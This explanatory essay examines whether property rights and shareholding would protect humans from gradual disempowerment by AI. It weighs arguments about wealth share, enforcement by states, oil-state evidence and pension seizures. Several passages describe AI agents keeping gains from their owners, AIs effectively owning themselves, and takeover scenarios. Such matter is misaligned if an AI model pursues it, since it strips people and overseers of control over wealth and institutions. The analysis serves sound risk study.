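# The property-rights and shareholder objection to gradual disempowerment

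## What is gradual disempowerment, and how are property rights supposed to prevent it?

Gradual disempowerment is a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) replaces humans in the economy, culture and the state, and humans lose influence over all three without any AI system seizing power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* and argued that it could end in human extinction. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

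According to the property-rights objection, people can live well without being useful, as long as they own things under a law that AIs obey. A retired person in a rich country can live without paid work because she has savings and shares, and other people respect her ownership of them. If AIs ran the economy and respected people's property too, all of humanity might retire in the same way.

### How the loss would happen

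Kulveit and colleagues observe that large institutions mostly give people what they want, and offer two reasons. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so an institution that ruins its people tends to ruin itself. The paper calls this second effect implicit alignment.

Dependence on people is easiest to see in the economy. In the United States consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Shops stock coffee because customers can pay for it, mainly with money they earn by working. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a dictator needs people in the security services, who can refuse orders. In culture, ideologies have so far needed human believers, so one that destroys its followers usually disappears.

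AI could remove the need for people in all these places. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to humans. A person using a calculator, for example, still decides what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over the deciding as well. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that keeps humans in charge of its investments loses business to firms that don't, and a state that insists on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Deliberate control then weakens too, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers, and consumers without wages have less to spend.

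Kulveit and colleagues argue that trouble in one system spreads to the others. If the labour market fails, a healthy state might support people by, say, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but this shifts the burden onto the state. A government funded by AI profits depends less on its citizens, much as an oil state does, while the citizens now depend on the government for their income. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

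This argument is based on incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that nobody has observed an economy or a state that runs without people, so it is hard to know how much institutions behaved well because they needed people and how much because of votes, law and habit. Of these, the property-rights objection relies mainly on law.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans stay well off or even grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In the absolute case, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. The relative case already allows for comfortable shareholders, since people might still gain "through capital ownership, government redistribution, or universal basic income schemes" as labour's share of GDP falls toward zero. Kulveit and colleagues still count this as an enormous loss of human potential,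 because almost all economic activity might end up serving goals that have nothing to do with people.

The absolute case is worse and could come about in several ways. AIs might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might stop making resource-intensive goods for customers who account for little of the world's spending, so that food becomes unaffordable while virtual entertainment costs almost nothing. A state that no longer needs its people might also restrict their freedoms.

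### Hanson's preference for law

The economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on law in a 2009 blog essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, some fifteen years before *Gradual Disempowerment* was published. He was arguing with two dozen participants in a workshop on the future of AI, most of whom thought it very important that future robots have the right values.

Hanson bases his argument on a comparison with emigration. A woman who has to move to another country will look for people she knows and likes, a place that pays for her skills and sells good things cheaply, and safety from theft and violence. These will matter to her more than how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. If she is retiring, she can care less about the market for her skills, but the other considerations still apply. Hanson thinks that humans among vastly more capable robots would be like the retiree. They would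 have little work to sell, so they should care mostly that the robots are law-abiding enough to respect human property. He expected that in so rich a world, human "retirement income" would buy a "comfortable if not central place".

The essay says that humans could prosper for a long time if robots keep the peace with them by the same law that the robots use among themselves. Hanson repeated the point in April 2010, in comments on a paper about superintelligence by the philosopher David Chalmers, and gave a reason for it in a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*. In that post he recommended strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, through which an older generation pays a younger one to look after it and preserve its loyalties. He argued that later generations would hesitate to break deeply entrenched contract law because one breach might unravel other contracts that their own society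 depends on. He granted that this might not work in every scenario.

The argument depends largely on humans and AIs sharing a legal system. If humans had a separate one, AIs could abolish it without disrupting anything they use. They would have more to lose from abolishing a registry that recorded their own shares as well as humans' shares.

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, argues that once robots do almost all jobs, human income has to come from assets such as stock, patents and real estate, and people without enough assets, insurance or charity "could starve". Much of the essay concerns one kind of robot, the brain emulation or "em", which is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Hanson imagines humans living comfortably on investments in the em economy, and he bases his hope for their safety on the observation that "we rarely kill our retirees and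 take their stuff". He worries most about instability. Ems might run a thousand times faster than humans and so pack a few millennia of history, with its wars and revolutions, into a few calendar years. A human's title to her shares would have to survive all of it, and few property titles have lasted that long.

Hanson's later essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published by Quillette in 2023, concedes much more. It divides the world into the AIs, the owners of AIs and of what AIs need, and everyone else, a group that includes almost everyone alive today. If the transition came suddenly, that last group would lose most of its wealth, including its ability to earn a living wage. Even without a sudden shock, AIs might come to hold a growing share of wealth, leaving humans comfortable but no longer central to running civilisation. Hanson observes that many critics find this unacceptable even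 if AIs win their position fairly, by the rules that now decide which humans run things, but he does not share their objection.

### The exchange on the EA Forum

The objection reached the paper within hours. Under Kulveit's post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might even be a good thing. The industrial revolution cost the aristocracy its influence, Barnett noted, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people lived better. (David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, has drawn a warning from the same class: as he put it in an interview with Rob Wiblin, the English aristocracy owned all the land and still mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth.)

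Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what humans would have to trade once machines outperformed them at almost everything. Barnett answered that they would have land, businesses and financial investments, and that retirees already live this way, on savings, investments and government welfare. Welfare is an odd example, because it is a payment that a legislature can cut rather than an asset the retiree owns.

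Turner had also asked what "lawfully" could mean once humans had lost their power over courts and force. Barnett replied that every individual is already in that position. The rest of society could easily kill or rob any one of us, but most of us do not live in fear of it because society maintains laws that protect individuals. AIs that were collectively stronger than humans could live under such laws too.

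This argument is better than it may look, but it depends on who makes up "the rest of society". An individual today is safe among people who are each as weak as she is and want the same protection. If AIs replaced most of those people, she would be safe only if the AIs wanted that protection for themselves, which is Hanson's condition again.

The thread ends with two further questions from Turner, posted on 5 February 2025. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat, and whether living off capital assumes that humans earn at least as good a return as AIs do. If humans earn less, Turner suggested, the AIs would eventually own everything.

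The chimpanzee comparison is not quite fair, because AIs will start out under our legal system, while humans never lived under one made by chimpanzees. It does show that a law protects the weaker party only if the stronger party has some reason to uphold it. The question about returns needs more care, because people's share of total wealth can shrink without the amount they own shrinking.

### The objection in four premises

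Hope in property rights extends beyond Hanson and Barnett. An organiser of a workshop on life after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do all the work a human can) wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post AGI outcomes* that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This was a complaint about the state of the field. A plan of that kind has at least four parts, and each of them could fail:

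1. Humans own the capital when AI replaces their labour.
2. They keep enough of it afterwards.
3. Some power enforces their claims against anyone, human or AI, who would rather take the assets.
4. The income secures what matters to them.

How much each premise has to deliver depends on the outcome one wants to avoid.

| Premise | Enough to avoid absolute disempowerment | Needed to avoid relative disempowerment |
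|---|---|---|
| Ownership at the start | Each person has some assets, or a dependable claim on someone else's | Humans together hold most of the capital |
| Keeping it | The amount stays above the cost of a decent life | The human share of all wealth does not shrink |
| Enforcement | Courts and police protect people's assets and also their persons | The same, and owners' and voters' decisions take effect |
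| What the income secures | Food, housing and energy at the prices of the day | A real say over the economy, culture and the state |

The middle column is the more modest one, and it still asks for a lot. Take ownership at the start. "Humans own the capital" can be true while most humans own almost none of it, and Hanson himself writes in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages. His remedy is to split a global portfolio of stocks, bonds and property into two securities. One pays out only if automation suddenly takes most jobs, which he suggests defining as a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, before some set date. The other pays out only if that does not happen. Exactly one of them will pay, so their prices must add up to the price of the portfolio:

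p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E)

Here A is the portfolio and E is the sudden loss of jobs. Workers buy the first security and willing investors buy the second. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. This buys a single payout of one year's wages, which would support a worker for life only if asset values then rose steeply, as Hanson expects. He says he has not yet persuaded anyone who worries about AI to pursue the scheme.

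In a 2016 essay, Hanson thinks a robot economy might double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and he expects asset values to keep pace. Suppose one woman's holdings double only every two months, perhaps because she lives off part of the return. After a year she is 64 times richer, but her share of the world's wealth is a sixty-fourth of what it was. She can buy 64 times as much bread if its price hasn't changed, but only a sixty-fourth as much land if land prices have risen with the economy. She is therefore safer if she already owns the land she lives on. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' worry about land and energy. When people need something in fixed supply, a falling share of wealth can turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment, even if they are growing richer.

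If all four premises hold in the modest sense, absolute disempowerment does not happen, at least to people with assets, but relative disempowerment still can. A shareholder may receive every dividend and have no influence on what the company does or what sort of society it is building. Hanson's "comfortable if not central place" describes that situation, and Barnett defends it openly, arguing in part that AIs may be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. Kulveit and colleagues could therefore agree with Hanson that people would live comfortably and still hold that humanity had lost most of what its future could have been.

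## Would human shareholders keep their share of the wealth, and a say in how it is used?

Humans own almost all of the world's capital today. If the law keeps protecting everyone's property, whatever happens to jobs, it is not obvious how they would lose it. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

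Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, and asks who would get the money instead. If AIs earn no wages either, all income comes from capital, which humans own. If AIs do earn wages, competition may keep them low, because whenever an AI worker earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making more chips and running more copies, until the wage barely covers the hardware and electricity. If AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

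Davidson also doesn't see why competition would make owners poorer. A firm that insists on human managers may well lose to one that doesn't, but an owner can leave every decision to AIs and still collect the profits.

This is only partly reassuring, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. Davidson therefore expects power concentration, in which a few humans hold most wealth and power. He can imagine all humans losing out even if their AIs do what people want, but he guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals.

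Trammell and Patel explain the economics behind the first step in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). A hammer is of little use without a worker to swing it, so as tools pile up, each extra tool earns its owner less and workers earn more. They think this is why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40%. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%.

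A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, questioned Raymond Douglas, the paper's joint lead author, about this. The commenter could picture companies run entirely by AIs, but expected them to pass most of their surplus to shareholders, as companies do now, and asked, "how did the shareholders lose their purchasing power?" Kulveit and colleagues say little about this, except that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a fuller answer in an essay that Kulveit recommended in his reply to Davidson.

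### What happened to the landowners

Before the industrial revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital in almost every society and usually ran its politics too. Nobody was better placed to pay for factories, canals and railways. Yet within one or two centuries landowners had become a minor force, in many countries peacefully. Millidge thinks that human owners of capital could also become a minor force, even if they start out owning everything.

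Part of the reason is that capital changed form. Farmland earned a steady, well-known return, but factories could earn far more and multiply much faster, so industrialists who started with little soon overtook the landlords. The next form might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody trades yet, and people who own a lot of today's capital may be slow to switch to it.

Millidge doubts that investors who cannot predict which firms will succeed can rely on index funds in an upheaval, because these funds hold established firms and most of the growth then happens in new ones. Even today, nobody can buy a share in every start-up in Silicon Valley. Some of the best firms also hardly need outside investors. Many industrialists, for example, borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for later ones out of profits.

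Owners also lose some of the gains to the people, or AIs, they do business with. To keep all the gains, an owner would have to charge each of them the most they would be willing to pay. Landlords came close to this with tenant farmers, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield, but they could not do it with an industrialist, because only the industrialist knew what a factory on that field would earn. In the same way, AI agents might keep part of what they make in industries that their investors don't understand, and then reinvest it. Millidge argues that even small losses would be enough to erode the original owners' share over time. If they lost 1% of their share in each round of growth, they would have half of it left after about 69 rounds, and he thinks that incumbents today lose far more than 1%.

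Of the three mechanisms, leakage matters most to whether humans as a group lose out. Someone who misses the next railway boom ends up with a smaller share of the wealth, but if the railway's owners are human, humanity's share has not changed. Leakage can shift wealth from humans to AIs if AIs can keep what they earn, either because the law lets them own property, as some people propose, or because a human holds it for them.

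A commenter on Millidge's essay answered that the comparison fails if AIs are intent-aligned, meaning that they try to do what the person or body directing them wants. If aristocrats had held, for example, 90% of the capital, then 90% of the industrialists and 90% of the workers would have devoted themselves to making aristocrats richer. Davidson similarly argues that people would not need index funds if AIs invested for them, much as venture capitalists do for clients today. These are good replies, since whatever a loyal agent gains in a deal goes to its owner. But they hold only if almost every productive AI has a human owner and stays loyal in businesses that the owner cannot follow.

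Another commenter observed that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, often rich enough not to work. But this leaves out the landowning families that lost their wealth. Someone replied that landed rentiers, people who lived on income from their land, probably made up at least 1% of Europeans in the eighteenth century. If even a tenth of that proportion still lived this way, the United Kingdom would have about 68,000 of them, many times the number of its titled nobles. Nobody in the discussion had figures for what became of the typical landowning family. Like Barnett, Millidge doubts that the change left the aristocrats' descendants worse off, and he thinks that humans too might live very well while their share of the economy shrank.

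### How fast a share can shrink

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose that humans start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%, and that AI-held wealth grows faster by a constant margin *g*, with continuous compounding. The two are equal when

e^(*gt*) = 99, so *t* = ln(99) / *g* ≈ 4.6 / *g*

If AI-held wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, this takes about 230 years. If it grows 20 points faster, this takes about 23 years. The table uses the faster case, with human wealth growing at 10% a year and AI-held wealth at 30%.

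| | Start | After 23 years | After 46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wealth | 99 | 985 | 9,800 |
| AI-held wealth | 1 | 985 | 970,000 |
| Human share | 99% | 50% | 1% |

Humans are ten times richer when their share has fallen to half, and 99 times richer when it has fallen to 1%. So humans could lose their place in the economy without the shareholders in the LessWrong question losing any purchasing power, at least over goods whose prices stay the same.

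The outcome depends on the margin, and nobody knows what it would be. It might be zero if humans and AIs had the same investments and the same advice. But people have to spend money to live. If they earned the same return as AIs and spent 2% of their wealth each year while the AIs spent nothing, they would be on the 230-year path. Trammell and Patel argue similarly that, among humans, full automation would eventually leave almost everything to those who start out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth.

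The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Trammell and Patel should have applied their argument to AIs too. If AIs may own capital, he argued, the ones instructed to maximise returns will end up with all of it. He found it funny that the essay considers charitable trusts, but not AIs, as growing owners of capital. Trammell and Patel could answer that they were writing about a world in which only humans own things, but then their conclusion assumes the premise that Millidge disputes.

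Land is the exception if its price keeps pace with total wealth. After 46 years the human fortune would then buy only about a hundredth as much land as before, and renters would feel the price rise first. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AIs can use land and energy more efficiently than people, there will be market pressure to divert both from human uses. This may not happen soon. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of world income, and they think this share could stay low for a long time, until solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

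### Which humans own the shares

So far "humans" has meant all humans together, but most own very little. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stock in 2022.

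Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is close to the worst thing to own during automation, because it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. Much of a city home's value also comes from being near other people, which would matter less if nobody commuted. Land might become valuable eventually, but most houses come with little of it, whereas the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

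If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in the same index fund, the Gini coefficient for American income would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the American figure to exceed 0.75, because the rich own more of the assets that would gain most.

Small investors have also had trouble buying into AI companies. In his own 2025 reply to Davidson, David Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. This is no longer true of xAI or Anthropic. SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026 (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion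 (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). It set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), and many Americans may soon own some through the index funds in their pension plans. By June, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026).

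But by the time the public could buy shares in Anthropic, the growth that made it so valuable had already gone to founders, employees and private investors. The shares debuted at $111.50, according to *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026). Share counts in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that the whole company was worth about $1.9 trillion at that price. On these figures, the offering was about 4 or 5% of the company, and the part for retail investors was about 1% at most. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $27 billion, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Trammell and Patel expect private owners to keep capturing such growth before the public can invest, and note that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8%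 in 2000 to 19%.

Even where Duvenaud's point was most accurate, it did not show that AIs would overtake humans. A commenter replied that rules that keep ordinary people out of private companies keep AIs out at least as firmly, so the humans who are allowed in benefit. This is again the concentration of power that Davidson described.

People without capital would need redistribution or charity. Mowshowitz, who is untroubled by inequality as such, thinks a very small tax could make everyone rich in so wealthy a world, if humans could still collect it. Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital but worry that capital would move abroad to avoid it. Suppose an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new money into the one with lower taxes. At an interest rate of 5%, the investor would have twice as much there as in the other country after around a decade. At 100%,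 which fast automated growth might allow, this would take a year. Davidson says people could "easily" tax AI income at more than half, but because data centres can go wherever taxes are lowest, governments would have to cooperate. They would also have to still want to help people without capital.

### What shareholders decide

Owning a company is different from running it. Douglas told the LessWrong commenter, "I have very little sense of what my current stocks are doing," and added that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what goes on in their own companies. The commenter agreed but didn't think this did much harm, because companies still mostly do what is good for shareholders, which is why people are happy to buy shares. If shareholders wanted to spend their money on art or on filling the world with happy lizards, they probably could.

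This is a fair description of shareholding today, and some evidence supports it. Technology companies increasingly go public with two or more classes of stock, so that founders keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors with hardly any say have therefore done well, but under human managers whom courts, journalists and large investors can more or less understand. Millidge expects AI managers to know far more than their investors and act much faster, so humans could lose practical control of companies long before they lost ownership.

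Small shareholders already have little control. In *A Paradigm for Understanding Shareholder Disenfranchisement*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci and Christina Sautter describe a gap between shareholders' formal rights and their real power. Small investors in ExxonMobil leave roughly 75% of their shares unvoted, and the company now lets them sign a standing instruction to vote with the board. A Texas law requires shareholders to own at least $1 million of stock, or 3% of the company if that is less, before they can put a proposal to a vote.

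Someone who buys Anthropic's stock gets a claim on its wealth but almost no influence over its AI, even by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before going public, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company owned by the co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes. The filing, as Lichtenberg quotes it, warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. There may be good reasons to keep an AI company out of the hands of investors who mainly want a return.

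Kulveit worries that humans in general could lose control of wealth that is still nominally theirs, and gives the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as an example. Its predecessors began collecting customs for the Crown around the thirteenth century, when the king could spend the money and had considerable say over it. Officials still collect it in the king's name, but he no longer decides how it is spent. AIs might likewise collect income in the name of humans who had no real say over its use.

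A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power so quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they could see what had happened to others, including Louis XVI of France. This reading suggests that AIs would have to take power by force, at least somewhere, which is an ordinary AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment. The history weakens Kulveit's example, but it would take much less to sideline shareholders, because kings fought to rule and most shareholders have never tried to run the companies they own.

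It also matters whom the AIs obey. A reply to *on owning galaxies*, a LessWrong post sceptical about property rights, suggests that AIs may keep following the specification their company writes for them, in the spirit the company intended. Property rights might well survive in that case. Another commenter pointed out that engineers and executives write the specification, not shareholders. During a fast transition, most shareholders would have no direct way to change it, so even perfect intent alignment would leave them dependent on what those few people chose to put in.

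## Would states still enforce the property of people they do not need?

A share is usually an entry in a database. It has value because its owner can sue if the company refuses to pay what it owes, and because officers will enforce the court's order. According to the enforcement reply, property rights hold only while some power, in practice the state, enforces them. States have protected people's property partly because they needed those people.

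Kulveit returned to the first part of this argument in February 2026, when he criticised how economists picture the world after AGI. Most of their models assume secure property rights. Kulveit objects that this assumes a lot about politics, because an enforcer has to notice when someone breaks the rules, be strong enough to stop them and be willing to do so impartially. Communist, colonial and totalitarian governments have all taken property on a large scale without AI. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, one of the works he criticises, predicts who would be richest after a long period of investing, but the prediction holds only if somebody protects their fortunes throughout.

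He adds a small calculation. Suppose that a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. The numbers are only illustrative, and the multiplication works only if the assumptions are independent, which secure property and stable government surely are not. One could also do the same sum against the enforcement reply. It needs AI to replace people in several roles, governments to care less about people as a result, and courts and elections to fail to prevent this.

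### Why states have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues take much of their history from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service. A state that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Duvenaud thinks private property has a similar origin. He argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

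AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens' cooperation for tax revenue. A badly treated worker can work less, emigrate or hide her income, and even basic tax collection depends on most people complying voluntarily. If AI companies produced most of the income, a government could collect most of its revenue from them. People might still pay indirectly as shareholders, but a company's profits do not fall because its shareholders are unhappy with the government.

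A state that wants growth may protect owners for longer than it protects workers. Investors will not pay for data centres that a government might seize, so the state has a reason to protect investors even if it has no use for anyone's labour. That reason would weaken if AI companies paid for their expansion out of profits, as many of the industrialists Millidge describes did.

Soldiers and police have also restrained governments. They can refuse orders, overthrow a government that mistreats their families, or let others overthrow it. Automated forces would remove these risks. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government stop unrest before it puts pressure on officials. Duvenaud points out that someone who goes on the radio today and claims to be the new president still has to win over many soldiers, while with a robot army the administrator's password might be enough.

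Courts and ministries depend on people too, and officials use their own judgment in applying the rules. If AIs did most of the drafting and interpreting, the law might become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI help. A shareholder with a valid claim could then be unable to tell whether the court had treated it fairly.

### Losing property without a seizure

A state can take people's property through ordinary law, since it sets taxes and decides which contracts are enforceable and who can make them. Duvenaud gives the example of property tax, which some people defend today because it encourages older people in large houses to move out and make room for families. He imagines a future in which a few humans live on an acre of land that could instead support millions of virtual beings, and the government regards this as "criminally decadent".

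The growth rates used earlier, 10% a year for human wealth and 30% for AI-held wealth, show how far an ordinary tax could go. After 46 years human wealth has grown about 99-fold and total wealth about 9,800-fold. Suppose that a woman's income grows in line with human wealth and the price of her land in line with total wealth. If she starts out paying 1% of her income in land tax, and the tax rate never changes, she ends up owing

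1% × 9,800 / 99 ≈ 99%

of her income. She would have to sell some or all of the land, although nobody had broken a law or even passed a new one. A legislature could easily prevent this by exempting people's homes, but it would have to want to.

Kulveit and colleagues' warning about shifting the burden onto the state therefore applies to shareholders as well as to people on a basic income. The state has to protect the shares and pay the income when it has less reason to do either.

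None of this makes the loss certain. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep some small rent forever, and that keeping humans alive might be very cheap. He claims that humans would be very vulnerable.

### Does the state matter more than it does now?

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit wrote that the state would become a more "load-bearing" part of the system if people lived off their property. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. He agreed that the state would matter more to people who needed redistribution, but expected many people to own capital and not need it.

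Duvenaud, replying on Kulveit's behalf, wrote that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

Duvenaud is right about the size of the loss. Suppose that two women have $300,000 each in savings and one of them also earns $60,000 a year. If the government takes their savings, the one with a job loses the equivalent of five years' pay, while the other loses everything she lives on. But the greater loss doesn't make the government more likely to take the money. If the chance was one in a thousand while both women worked, it could still be one in a thousand after one of them stopped. To show that it would rise, Duvenaud has to rely on the argument about what states need.

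The risk of expropriation might even fall if most voters lived on dividends, since a government that reduced their dividends would probably lose the next election. But this protection depends on wide ownership, and many Americans own no stock. If their wages disappeared, they would have good reason to vote for heavy taxes on those who did own some. Many people who worry about gradual disempowerment would welcome such taxes. But a government able to tax AI profits at more than half, as Davidson suggests, could also take a retiree's shares, and which it did would depend only on politics.

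Duvenaud expects politics to be rough if people's only income comes from the government. The only way to get ahead would then be to campaign for larger payments to one's own group, and many citizens might become full-time activists. This constant pressure would give the government a motive to reduce its citizens' influence.

### What oil states show

States that get most of their income from oil or similar sources, which political scientists call rentier states, come closest to being able to do without their people. Oil takes few workers to produce, and the money often goes straight to the government.

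The evidence on these states partly supports Kulveit and colleagues. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviewed a literature of hundreds of studies published since 2001 and found robust evidence that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power longer and to increase some kinds of corruption. According to a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), a handful of studies have concluded that the curse is an illusion.

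The doubts are mainly about cause and effect. Bad government may cause a country to depend on oil, by making its other industries fail, rather than the other way round. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to get around this problem by comparing countries with their own past, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many of their tests countries became slightly less so. Ross and the economist Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appears from around 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and begun to keep the money. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to governments or to private owners.

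Geology offers another test, because governments do not choose what lies under their territory. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, to separate the effect of oil from the effect of bad government. It finds that oil makes countries richer but also holds back democracy, limits the ability to raise taxes and increases corruption. It finds no sign that oil leads to more coups.

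Most of this research is about democracy and corruption rather than property. *Oil Wealth and Property Rights* presents a theory of why an oil elite might want weak property rights: secure property would let other people grow rich enough to challenge it. The elite therefore rewards its supporters for accepting weak rights and punishes its opponents, for example by shutting them out of state jobs. If this carried over to AI, the people most at risk would be the government's wealthy rivals, rather than retirees with modest index funds, who pose no threat to it.

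Research on Middle Eastern oil producers suggests that rulers are most likely to repress private business when oil income per person is moderate. When that income is very high or very low, rulers who want to stay in power have more reason to support private business. The evidence is descriptive, but it is a problem for the enforcement reply because an automated economy might produce far more income per person than any oil field.

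Oil states are an imperfect guide. They still need soldiers and clerks, so their record may understate what would happen if a government needed nobody. But the best-supported finding is that oil helps existing dictatorships survive, not that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The evidence gives a Norwegian or Canadian shareholder only a weak reason to expect to lose her rights, but a stronger reason to think she would have trouble regaining them if she did.

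### How safe are retirees?

Hanson and his critics both use retirees as an example, but neither side examines in much detail what protects them. Retirees vote, and in many countries more reliably than the young. They have children and grandchildren who work and would have to support them if their savings disappeared. Most workers also expect to retire one day, so a worker who votes to take pensioners' savings puts her own old age at risk.

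Humans who had retired from an AI economy would lose much of the protection that retirees have now, because the AIs doing the work would not be their children and would never grow old and need a pension themselves. Retirees would still have the vote, and it could protect them more than it does now because they would make up almost the whole electorate instead of a minority. But it would protect them only as long as elections still decided what the state did.

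Even with these protections, governments have sometimes taken pension savings. In late 2008 Argentina took over its private pension funds, which held about $30 billion for some 9.5 million people. Savers lost their individual accounts and were promised a state pension instead, and the law guaranteed that their benefits would be at least as good as before.

Hungary did something similar in 2010 and 2011. About three million people had compulsory private pension savings, worth roughly $14 billion in total. The government told them that anyone who kept a private account would stop building up a state pension, and all but about 100,000 moved to the state system. Those who moved could withdraw any returns above inflation. The state kept the rest and used much of it to reduce its debt.

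Whether either case counts as expropriation is debatable, since the savers got a claim on future governments in place of the assets they had owned. A later parliament could cut that claim. Most of the savers were still working, so few faced the immediate hardship that Duvenaud describes.

These cases show that elected governments can take pension savings. They also count against a simple version of the enforcement reply, because both governments needed the savers as workers and taxpayers and took their accounts anyway. Being needed may do more to limit how badly a government treats people after it takes their property than to prevent the taking. Neither government could have expected to stay in office if it had left millions of its workers without any prospect of a pension.

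### Who would control the state?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more hopeful that voters could stay in charge. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Each of its legal acts would need the company's digital certificate. AIs can copy themselves, merge and disappear, which makes property rights hard to enforce against them. Even a well-meaning court cannot help a woman recover her money if nobody can tell which AI took it. With a certificate, she would know which company to sue, and the court would know which assets to seize.

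They acknowledge that A-corps might accumulate a large part of the economy, and answer that governments could tax these firms and share out the proceeds. For other kinds of disempowerment they rely on politics, arguing that humans will keep the vote and can use it to bar AIs from critical sectors or to let an A-corp grow only if it has a good record.

This argument has some merit, since democracies today protect many people whose work they do not need, including people too ill or disabled ever to work. But these people live among a majority that the state does need, and many have relatives in that majority. Arbel and colleagues also assume that voting will remain effective, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. An election changes policy only if officials, police and soldiers accept the result, and AI might replace them.

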